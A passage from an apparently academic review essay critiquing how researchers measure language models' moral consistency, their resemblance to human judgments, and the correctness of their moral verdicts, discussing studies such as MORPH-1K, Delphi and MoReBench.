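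### Contradictions in modal logic

That makes a contradiction rate of 78% surprising. Pegah Nokhiz, Aravinda Ruwanpathirana and Helen Nissenbaum reported it in *Incoherent by Design?*, using a more demanding test on less capable models. They looked for contradictions within each of three schools of ethics: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express.

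They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The others are about library funding, a hospital's choice between care for ten dying children and a clinic that would save 50 adults a year, and the firing of a remorseful employee. For each scenario and school, they wrote three prompts. Each prompt repeats the scenario, adds a sentence in the spirit of the school without naming it, and ends with "Is this morally correct?" They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B).

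The researchers then translated the 108 answers into modal logic, partly by hand and partly with Google's Gemini. Modal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for what is necessary or possible, and one branch of it has operators for what is obligatory (O), permissible (P) or forbidden (F). Lying can't be both forbidden, F(lie), and permissible, P(lie), so two answers that together imply both contradict each other. Each combination of model, scenario and school had three answers, which form three pairs, and the researchers reported the share of those pairs that conflict.

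According to one of GPT-OSS-20B's answers about the dementia case, for example, a strict Kantian ethic forbids any lie (Kant's ethics is the best-known form of deontology). According to another, Kantian ethics permits a lie to someone who lacks the capacity to understand, if it preserves her dignity. The researchers counted this as a contradiction. Both answers end by defending the lie, so a test that compared only verdicts would have found the model consistent. The statements conflict only if "strict Kantian" and "Kantian" mean the same thing.

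In a weaker case, one of Llama's answers based the rightness of the choice on motives and consequences, and another based it on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Both claims can be true, so they don't logically contradict each other. The paper says only that the statements "do not completely align", but it counts the pair as a conflict.

The prompts also differ in more than wording. One deontological prompt on the dementia case says that lying violates a universal duty, then asks whether it is right to lie. Another says that telling the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, then asks whether it is right to tell the truth. Because the two prompts ask about opposite acts and give different arguments, a thoughtful person could emphasize different things in answering them without being incoherent.

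The 78% comes from this scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted across the three models. The published fractions imply these counts for the whole study:

| Conflicting pairs | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |
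| All | 5 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 19 of 108 |

The overall rate is 18%, and more than a third of the conflicts come from the one dementia case. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that four scenarios are few and that translation into logic can lose nuance. Their results support the claim that three small models, given different arguments about the same case, sometimes wrote statements that the researchers judged incompatible, but they are weak evidence about larger models. The method's main advantage over measuring the distance between embeddings is that it identifies the two conflicting statements, so a reader can check whether they really conflict.

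### Irrelevant material in MORPH-1K

Kilov and colleagues test moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, rather than verdicts. They object to using a model as the judge because it would itself need the ability being tested. They call this a bootstrapping problem and avoid it by using a fixed embedding to compare lists of features, which takes no moral judgment.

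The 1,000 stories pair each of 50 combinations of moral themes with each of four settings: personal relationships, work, society, and dealings with outsiders. The themes come from a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In one story, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older members, and Anika wants to replace the ritual with a paid agency.

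The researchers then added three kinds of noise. Some stories followed an unrelated anecdote that was unpleasant, neutral or pleasant, such as an encounter with a drunk man at a railway station. Others followed an unrelated chat between a user and a chatbot. For the third kind, GPT-5.4 added irrelevant details to the story itself, such as a clock ticking and cups touching the table while the Patels talk.

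Two experts checked the details added to 30 of the stories and agreed almost completely that they were irrelevant. But one detail added to the Patel story is that Anika works as a nurse, which a reader might well consider relevant to who should care for her relatives.

To compare the two versions of a story, the researchers pool the features that a model lists over three runs. They look up the closest match for each feature in the other version's list and average the similarities. If *A* and *B* are the two lists, the score is

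*S*(*A* → *B*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ max cos(*a*, *b*),

where |*A*| is the number of features in *A*, the sum runs over them, and the maximum is over the features *b* in *B*. The cosine, cos(*a*, *b*), is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose a model lists a promise and a risk of harm for the clean story, and the same two features plus a financial cost for the noisy one. If the matches score 0.95 and 0.85, the clean-to-noisy score is 0.90. If the cost's best match scores 0.60, the noisy-to-clean score is 0.80. The two directions can differ, so the researchers report both.

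For eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86. Embeddings of any two texts about moral problems are somewhat alike, so a raw score of 0.80 means little by itself. To set a floor for each model, Kilov and colleagues made 500 pairs of unrelated stories and measured how similar the model's feature lists were within each pair. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, and every model scored at least about 0.15 above its own. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below its floor in several conditions, so the test can detect a large failure.

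The measure may still miss small changes. Suppose a model lists ten features for a noisy story. Nine match the clean list at 0.88, but the tenth, prompted by the noise, has a best match of only 0.50. The average is 0.84, in the middle of the published range, even though an irrelevant feature has entered the model's assessment. The number of listed features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content differently, but concede that the changes could be moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect.

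The floor is also a weak comparison, because exceeding it shows only that the two lists have more in common than lists for unrelated stories. The paper doesn't report a ceiling, which would be the similarity between two sets of answers to the same clean story. If the ceiling were 0.86, the noise would have had almost no effect, but if it were 0.97, the noise would have reduced the similarity considerably.

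A model could identify the same features every time and still identify the wrong ones. Kilov and colleagues argue that models identify the right features in clean stories and the same features when noise is added, so they also identify the right features in noisy stories. MORPH-1K tests only whether the features stay the same when noise is added. To support the claim about clean stories, Kilov and colleagues cite earlier studies that compared models with people, including some in which people rated moral answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Those studies used other stories and mostly older models. The conclusion that the eight models are morally sensitive therefore still depends on human judgments, which Kilov and colleagues had hoped to avoid collecting again.

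Kilov and colleagues also concede that a model could score as perfectly invariant by giving a generic answer. A list such as "harm, fairness, duty, the interests of others" would fit almost any story and wouldn't change however much noise was added. Their floors offer some protection, because a model that gave this list for every story would have a floor as high as its score. But the floors wouldn't detect a model with a stock list for each type of story, such as one for family disputes and another for workplace fraud. Kilov and colleagues recommend occasional checks on the quality of the answers to the clean stories, which would need a reference from outside the model.

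### Why the results differ

The four teams used the word "consistent" for different relations between answers:

| Test | What changed between askings | What the researchers compared | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Wording | The meaning of answers and of rules drawn from them | A perfect score of 1 |
| Moore and colleagues | Wording, related question, format or language | Probabilities of supporting or opposing | People's scores, for two of the four kinds |
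| Nokhiz and colleagues | The argument in the prompt, and sometimes the act in question | Logical statements drawn from answers | No contradictions |
| Kilov and colleagues | Irrelevant material | Lists of morally relevant features | Similarity between unrelated stories |

The same pair of answers could pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a model gives a 55% probability that Maria may tell the brother under one wording of the question and 45% under another. A researcher who counts changed verdicts would record a failure, but on the scale used by Moore and colleagues the inconsistency is only 0.04 out of 0.46. If both answers mention the promise, the patient's privacy and the brother's health, their lists of features match almost perfectly. If promises to patients are always binding in one answer but have exceptions in the other, the logical test finds a contradiction, whether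 or not the verdicts differ.

What a score is compared with matters as much as the units. A SaGE score of 0.68 looks poor beside a perfect 1, while a MORPH-1K score of 0.80 looks good beside a floor of 0.63. We can't compare the two scores directly because they come from different formulas and embedding programs. But Bonagiri and colleagues' top score might have looked better if they had calculated a floor from unrelated questions, and Kilov and colleagues' score might have looked worse if they had compared it with 1.

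The studies also tested different models. Moore and colleagues found models with at least 34 billion parameters to be fairly consistent, but the largest model Nokhiz and colleagues used has 20 billion, and Bonagiri and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier. Nokhiz and colleagues also collected only one answer per prompt. Larger models still give inconsistent answers to identical questions up to 13% of the time, so we can't attribute the 18% of conflicting pairs to the changes in the prompts until someone runs the same prompts on the same models twice.

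## The case that claims about human values need human data

Moore and colleagues could say that large models are about as consistent as people only because they also tested people. Any claim that a model judges as people do also needs human answers. Calling a model "human-like" compares it with some group of people, so model output alone cannot establish that the description is true.

### A relation with two sides

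Suppose a model permits Maria, the nurse, to tell the brother in 90 of the 100 times it is asked. In one town, 90% of residents would permit it too, and in another only 20% would. The model's answers are the same in both scenarios, but the claim that it judges this case as the residents do is true only of the first town. Asking the model a million more times would make the 90% figure more precise, but we still wouldn't know which town we live in. The same argument applies to claims that a model is more cautious than people, as steady as people, or biased in the way people are.

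We already know a good deal about people's values without surveys, such as that most people condemn torturing a child for fun. But this knowledge is still human evidence, gathered informally, and it doesn't extend to questions people disagree about. Few of us could say, for example, whether 40% or 60% of our neighbours would let Maria speak.

Human data is still needed even though a model learns from text that people wrote. That training is a good reason to expect some resemblance between the model's answers and people's, but it doesn't show how close the resemblance is. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot can also move its answers away from people's. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with and without this later training and concluded that it was the likely source of two biases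 that set models apart from people.

The argument is only about the evidence that claims about human values need, so someone can accept all of it and still think a model ought to judge better than most people do.

### Which people, and what they read

Any claim about human values has to rest on data from particular people. Cheung and colleagues began with 285 people chosen to represent the United States. Machidon and colleagues used five annotators from a broadly Central European background, with three for each item. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) took its human verdicts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum has over 22 million subscribers, but Russo and colleagues acknowledge that it attracts people who are comfortable discussing their lives online.

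The number of annotators a study needs depends on its claim. Five are enough to show that a model can match people's verdicts without matching their reasons, since a few clear examples would do, but too few to estimate how often this happens across Europe, let alone the world. Researchers who recruit online also have to check that the answers came from people.

The people and the model should also answer the same question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models match people did not hold, because the way the options were presented had distorted them. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes the obvious precaution of giving models the same wording, options and rating scale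 as people. The comparison may still be unfair, because a format that has little effect on people may have a large effect on a model.

Russo and colleagues reworded the Reddit posts in their study because models learn from Reddit, and a model might recall the forum's verdict on a post instead of judging it. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, had GPT-4o-mini retell each one in neutral language, and kept the 7% that the same model never recognised as coming from the forum. But the commenters had read the original posts. If a retelling left out a sneer that had annoyed them, the model judged a milder story, and the difference in verdicts would look like a difference in values. Asking people to judge some of the retellings would show how much of the difference comes from the rewriting.

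### Majorities and distributions

Researchers who have collected human verdicts must decide whether to compare the model with the majority verdict or with the distribution of verdicts. In this invented example, 100 people judge four acts, and two models judge each act 100 times. The figures are the percentages of answers that call each act acceptable.

| Act | People | Steady model | Varied model |
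|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to lend a brother money | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| Missing a friend's wedding for work | 60 | 100 | 45 |
| Reading a teenager's messages | 55 | 100 | 45 |
| Selling a car without mentioning a fault | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| **Majority verdicts matched** | | **4 of 4** | **2 of 4** |
| **Average distance from people** | | **25 points** | **10 points** |

The steady model matches every majority verdict, while the varied model does no better than chance. But someone who learned about people from the steady model would conclude that nobody objects to reading a teenager's messages, when 45 people in 100 do. The varied model represents the population's views much more accurately, even though it gets the majority verdict wrong on two close votes.

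Russo and colleagues compared distributions. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma on average. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then calculated

Δ = |*p*(people) − *p*(model)|,

where *p* is the share of answers that call the behaviour acceptable. Among ten models, OpenAI's o1 came closest to the commenters, with an average Δ of 0.23. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.29. A panel that pooled answers from different models did slightly better than any one of them, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a certain age and gender didn't help. All these models are now old.

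The averages don't show how much Δ depended on agreement among commenters. When more than 90% of commenters agreed, the models' answers were split in much the same way as theirs. Δ rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the panel when commenters were split almost evenly, because the models mostly gave one verdict, usually "acceptable".

Chance explains little of this. With 32 answers, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss an even split by about 0.07 on average, and a 95-to-5 split by about 0.03. The tendency of a model to give the same answer each time explains much more. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a Δ of 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do, even though it never sided with the minority. The pattern is therefore evidence that one model, asked 32 times, doesn't reproduce the disagreement among 32 people, but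 not that models judge hard cases badly.

One person asked 32 times wouldn't reproduce a crowd's range of answers either. A crowd is therefore the wrong comparison for testing whether a model judges like a typical person, but it suits the claim, made by some researchers, that a model could stand in for survey participants. These models fail that test. Russo and colleagues were concerned with moral advice, which they argue people seek mostly in contested cases, where hearing several views is useful. They acknowledge, though, that a user often sees only one reply.

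They also counted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations, using a program that sorts them into 60 types. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both groups. But the models' top ten made up 82% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35% of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some narrowing is expected when the explanations come from a few models answering a fixed prompt rather than thousands of strangers writing freely, though the difference is large.

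To make the models more human-like, the researchers needed more human data. They counted which values commenters mentioned on each topic. Each time they asked the model for a judgment, they drew a different handful of those values and told it to judge by them. The average Δ fell from 0.22 to 0.08, but the values came from the same dataset they tested on, so the method might do less well on new dilemmas. On the most divided dilemmas, they report a fall from 0.31 to 0.05. This is hard to explain, because even a model that imitated people perfectly would usually be off by more than 0.05 over 32 answers.

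### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues found that a model can reproduce people's verdicts, and even how people split over them, yet explain those verdicts differently than people do. Their leading models matched the human majority roughly 88% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

But the two rates measure different things. When three annotators choose between two labels, they are either unanimous or split two to one, and a random pair from a split trio agrees only a third of the time. An 88% agreement rate for pairs implies that the annotators were unanimous on about 82% of items. A typical annotator matched the majority on all of those and on two-thirds of the rest, or about 94% overall. Some of this lead over the models is automatic, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Comparing the models with one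 annotator at a time would be fairer.

Annotators and models differed most clearly in their reasons on items that pair a duty with an excuse. In one item, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across such items, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). When annotators named a principle, it was usually promise-keeping, which appeared much less often in the models' answers.

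The difference in grounds could affect later verdicts. Suppose the next driver says he needn't pay because he has just washed his car. Someone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant can reject this one for the same reason, but someone who rejected the first only because stealing is wrong has no objection yet. However, a model's stated reason may not have produced its verdict, and Machidon and colleagues claim only that the models *express* different grounds. A researcher would have to test the models on cases like the washed car to find out whether the grounds affect their verdicts.

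When selecting the principles behind these excuses, people agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the models. Two annotators' selections overlapped by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an annotator's and a model's by 0.24. The stronger evidence that the models differ from people is that their choices differed in a consistent direction, towards condemning the whole situation. But with a pool of five annotators, a shared reading of the word "irrelevant" in the instructions could have produced part of that difference.

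### One sorting task for people and models

Verdicts on separate cases don't show how someone would trade one value off against another. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied these trade-offs with a Q-sort, in which a person sorts statements by importance into columns of fixed size. The study used 140 moral statements and nine columns, from −4 to +4. Each end column holds only eight statements, so nobody can rate everything as vital.

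Thirty-five people living in 22 countries did the sorting on a screen. Twelve models each did it 20 times, ten at each of two temperatures. The models wrote out full rankings, which the researchers cut into columns of the same sizes as the people's. The people's sorts formed three broad viewpoints, which the researchers named "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". The first was the largest, and 22 of the 35 sorts defined it.

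A model's consistency across runs was a poor guide to its similarity to people. At the lower temperature, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking every time (an average correlation of 0.997 between runs), while GPT-5.1's runs correlated at only 0.47. Yet on the main measure of similarity to people (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no correspondence), GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 0.37, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.07.

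The problem with this measure is that it compares a map of differences between people with a map of one model's fluctuations. The people's map places each of the 140 statements according to how the three viewpoints rank it, while a model's map places each statement according to how its position changes from run to run. If a model's rankings hardly change, its map is mostly noise, and if they never change, it has no map. Two Qwen models each gave the same ranking in every run, and Zheng and colleagues rightly leave these models' scores undefined. A model that copied the largest group's ranking exactly in every run would also have no score.

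A simpler check in the same paper avoids this difficulty. The researchers correlated each model's average ranking with whichever human viewpoint it matched best. Over 24 combinations of model and temperature, the median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. This is better evidence that the models' priorities differed from these people's. But when the researchers reworded GPT-5.1's instructions, its average rankings before and after correlated at only 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other, with three runs per prompt. If a model's ranking changes this much when its instructions are reworded, a poor match with people may mean that it has no settled priorities to compare. Human data were necessary to measure the match, but comparing the model's own rankings with each other showed that the result might mean little.

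### A flipped answer and an amplified bias

Cheung and colleagues make claims of both kinds in one study. They asked models either to advise on moral dilemmas or to answer as a person would. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. In many of the dilemmas, breaking a moral rule would do more good overall. The models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than the American sample did.

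A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most models also leaned towards answering "no", so that their advice depended on how the question was put. In Maria's case, such a model would answer "no" when asked whether she should tell the brother, and "no" again when asked whether she should keep the secret. If those are her only options, the two answers conflict, and we can see this without consulting anybody. The paper's other claims need different evidence:

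| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Most models' advice flips when the question is reversed | The models' answers to both versions |
| People's answers don't flip in this way | People's answers to both versions |
| Omission bias is stronger in models than in people | Both groups' answers to the same dilemmas |
| The biases probably come from chatbot training | Answers from models with and without that training |
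| Taking models' advice could amplify people's biases | People's decisions with and without the advice |

"Amplified" fits the omission bias, which the models showed more strongly than people did, but not the yes–no bias, which the people in the study lacked. In a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the models showed both biases again. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the people showed neither, so the models had no human bias to amplify in that setting. The claim in the last row is a warning about what might happen to people who rely on such advice. Comparing models with people who answered on their own can't confirm it.

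Even the direction of a bias can differ between models and people. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models instead lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

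Researchers can learn a lot about the yes–no bias without human answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, and states that comparison with people was not the goal. A model's "no" may reflect a bias toward the word itself, its printed position, or the verdict it expresses. Huang separated these possibilities by asking both whether the model approved of an act and whether it opposed it, and by printing "yes" first in half the trials and "no" first in the other half.

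Let *d* be the probability that a model endorses an act when endorsing it means saying "yes", minus the probability when endorsing it means saying "no". An unbiased model has a *d* of 0. If the pull of the word is *w* and the pull of the first position is *p*, then

*d*(yes first) = *w* + *p* and *d*(no first) = *w* − *p*.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode, *w* was −0.70 and *p* was −0.21. With "yes" printed first, *d* was therefore −0.91, close to the worst possible score. With "no" first, it would be −0.49. Nearly all of the bias came from the word and its position rather than the verdict.

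GPT-5.6-Luna had the reverse problem. On yes/no questions without reasoning, its *d* was only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order and meaning, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether that meant approving or opposing. These results support strong claims about how the models' answers go wrong, but they don't show whether people would do better on the same forms.

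### People who contradict themselves

People often do badly on consistency tests, so a model can become less human-like as it becomes more consistent. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Someone can save them either by switching it to a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing a man into its path. People who judged the push first were more likely to rate the two acts alike. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

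In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the same researchers tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were encouraged to think about other versions of the case. Neither this nor expertise on the specific problems tested reduced the effect of order.

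A model that ignored the order of the cases would pass a consistency test but would not resemble these people. A researcher who wants to simulate survey participants needs the model to reproduce the order effect, but someone who wants moral advice does not.

To say whether people are more or less consistent than a model, a researcher also has to ask the same people both versions of a question. Psychologists often show each wording to a different group, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs can't accurately estimate the extent of framing effects. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in each group say that Maria may speak. Perhaps nobody's answer depends on the wording. Or, under the other wording, 40 of those 60 might switch to "no" and all 40 who said "no" might switch to "yes". The total would still be 60, although 80 people in 100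 had changed their answers. It is therefore a mistake to compare the difference between two human groups with the number of pairs on which a model changes its answer.

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In one experiment, 288 people, nearly all British, rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rated them again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other, and another 11% moved to or from the midpoint. Few of the changes seem to have come from reflection, since people who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing the cases accounted for less than a fifth of them.

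The changes in people's own ratings limit how well any model could match an individual. About three-quarters of the ratings stayed on the same side of the scale or at the midpoint after a week, so a model that predicted people's first ratings with that accuracy would do as well as the people themselves. A researcher who took 100% as the standard would report that the model fell far short.

Comparing the 14% with the 4 to 13% of verdicts that changed when Van Nuenen put identical questions to four models doesn't establish that models are at least as steady as people. The people answered on a seven-point scale and had a week between ratings to forget their first answers, while the models judged different dilemmas on a different scale without that gap. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same dilemmas twice on the same scale.

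## The case that moral correctness needs a defended moral standard

A model that predicted people's moral judgments as accurately as those people repeat them when asked again would be very human-like, but it would be right only where they are right. Anyone who claims that a model's moral judgments are correct therefore has to say what makes a judgment correct, and defend that standard.

### From "is" to "ought"

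In 1739, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. A researcher needs the premise that whatever most people think is permissible is permissible in order to get from a survey result such as "most people think this act is permissible" to "this act is permissible". That premise is a moral claim, so no survey can establish it, and it has clear counterexamples.

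The polling company Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. If a researcher in 1958 had made an answer key from majority opinion, a model whose answers condemned these marriages under every rewording of the question would have scored perfectly on consistency and agreement with the majority, but its answers would have been wrong. A key made the same way in 2021 would contain the right answer, but majority approval isn't what makes it right, because the couples were doing the same thing in 1958.

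A relativist could reply that the marriages were wrong by the standards of 1958 and that an act can't be wrong in any other way. On that view, an answer key based on majority opinion is correct by definition. But this implies that the people who campaigned for these marriages in 1958 were mistaken until enough others agreed with them, which is hard to believe. A researcher may still accept relativism, but it is a philosophical position that needs its own argument.

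A defended moral standard still needs human judgment. The case against the 1958 majority opposed to interracial marriage rests on judgments, such as that skin colour is no reason to forbid a marriage. Unlike a headcount, these judgments are reasons that other people can examine and dispute.

### Delphi and its critics

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts, online in 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Its answers were that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is OK, and killing one to please a child is wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that on new examples from the same collection, Delphi predicted "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general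 language model of the time.

An answer counted as "correct" here if it matched the crowd's. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that Delphi's makers described it as a model of descriptive ethics but had built something that issues moral verdicts. A descriptive report would say that most of a group of online workers, largely white and American, thought an act was wrong, whereas Delphi's output was "It's wrong". Talat and colleagues also pointed out that diverse judgments are a strength in a survey but a problem for a model that must give one verdict, because diverse people contradict each other.

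Talat and colleagues mainly objected to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average of fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality in the same way, because moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that anyone can check. Even if they did, averaging would be unreliable, because it cancels errors in different directions but not errors that people share. If every fairgoer had relied on the same faulty scale, the average would have been as wrong as the scale. Prejudice is a shared error, and Talat and colleagues cite the acceptance of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States and present-day hostility to Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe.

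Some of Delphi's judgments weren't moral ones. Its answer to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "It's bad", which is sound health advice, but drinking the milk wouldn't be unethical.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as one part of a larger method. They cite John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed building ethics out of people's judgments about cases, and in 1971 added constraints from a theory of justice. In this method, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a thinker sometimes changes the theory to fit common judgments and sometimes rejects a common judgment because it is unjust. Delphi is meant to supply the common judgments. Jiang and colleagues also argue that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, so leaving moral norms out of them isn't a neutral choice.

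This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it means giving up the claim that Delphi's answers are correct. If justice sometimes requires rejecting a widely held belief, matching that belief can't make a verdict right. Rawls's 1951 proposal also relied on the considered judgments of competent judges, which is a stricter standard than the answers of online workers. The 92.8% is a good result for predicting a crowd's answers. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares such a system to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. The program would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

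### Expert rubrics

One alternative to counting verdicts is to ask experts what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about advice to a person and others about what an AI system should do when it acts on its own. Its 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma. Almost two-thirds of the experts had doctorates, and the rest had a lower degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. About 83% of the group came from the United States, Britain or Canada. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma and could add or edit them.

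The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, weighs the considerations against each other, helps the person to act and avoids harmful advice. Each has a weight from +3 (critically important) down to −3 (critically detrimental). The score is the share of the total weight that the answer satisfies,

*s* = Σ |*p*ⱼ| *q*ⱼ / Σ |*p*ⱼ|,

where *p*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *q*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. (This follows the paper's description in words. The formula printed there doesn't give a perfect answer the full score.)

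An invented rubric for Maria's promise to the dying patient shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the patient asked for secrecy | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Considers whether the brother's own health is at risk | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests asking the patient to reconsider | +2 | No | 0 |
| Advises Maria to falsify the patient's records | −2 | No | 2 |

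The answer scores 80%. It could get the same score whether it says Maria may tell the brother or must not, because none of the criteria cover the verdict. A blank answer would score 20% because it doesn't recommend falsifying records.

*MoReBench* checked that its rubrics don't favour one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, and other experts wrote essays of similar quality for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference easily explained by chance, while deliberately weaker essays had significantly different scores. Good essays by experts earned only about half of the marks, which shows that the rubrics are also demanding.

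A high score therefore shows that a model raises and connects the considerations that these experts think matter. It doesn't show that the model's verdict is right, and *MoReBench* chose dilemmas with several defensible conclusions. The review by a second expert also doesn't show whether two experts working separately would write similar rubrics.

A low score is harder to interpret. According to *MoReBench*'s table, the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48% of those on weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that results like these underestimate the models. They found that 44% of the human rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s own requirement that rubrics be general. For example, an overly specific criterion might give credit for telling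 Maria to consult the ethics committee but not for sending her to a senior colleague. Rewriting the rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics, as the experts had. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71% when it answered 100 of the dilemmas, but its rubrics for them covered 89% of what the human rubrics contained. This suggests that a model's answer can omit considerations that the model would list if asked for all of them. However, rubrics by LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, covered 86%. Because the two models' coverage is so close, the test may be measuring how easy it is to fill a long list with plausible considerations. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that listing considerations is only part of moral reasoning.

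### Cases on which the theories agree

A researcher can avoid choosing between moral theories by using only cases on which the theories agree. Suppose a nurse sells a patient's diagnosis to a newspaper. A utilitarian condemns the harm to the patient and to trust in hospitals, a deontologist condemns the breach of duty, and a virtue ethicist condemns the greed. The researcher can mark a model's answer of "permissible" as a mistake without saying which theory is right.

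MoralChoice, a 2023 dataset by Scherrer and colleagues, comes close to this. About half of its 1,367 scenarios have an obvious answer, such as one about whether to stop for a pedestrian on the road. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. Common sense isn't quite the same standard as agreement among theories, but both lead to the same answer on questions like the pedestrian one.

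Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. A model that recommends running over the pedestrian is wrong on any serious view, but passing shows only that a model avoids gross errors on questions most adults would find easy. The score doesn't measure how the model handles hard cases, where people are more likely to want advice. Even on easy cases, a high average can hide bad mistakes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues in which language models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making fundamental errors that people rarely make.

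Agreement among moral theories is also weaker evidence than it seems. Philosophers often reject a theory because it gives a shocking verdict on some case, so the surviving theories agree partly because they were tested against the same convictions. Snoswell and colleagues examined the frameworks behind existing tests and found that almost all were Western. If the philosophers' convictions contain a shared prejudice, the theories may contain it too.

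### Stated principles

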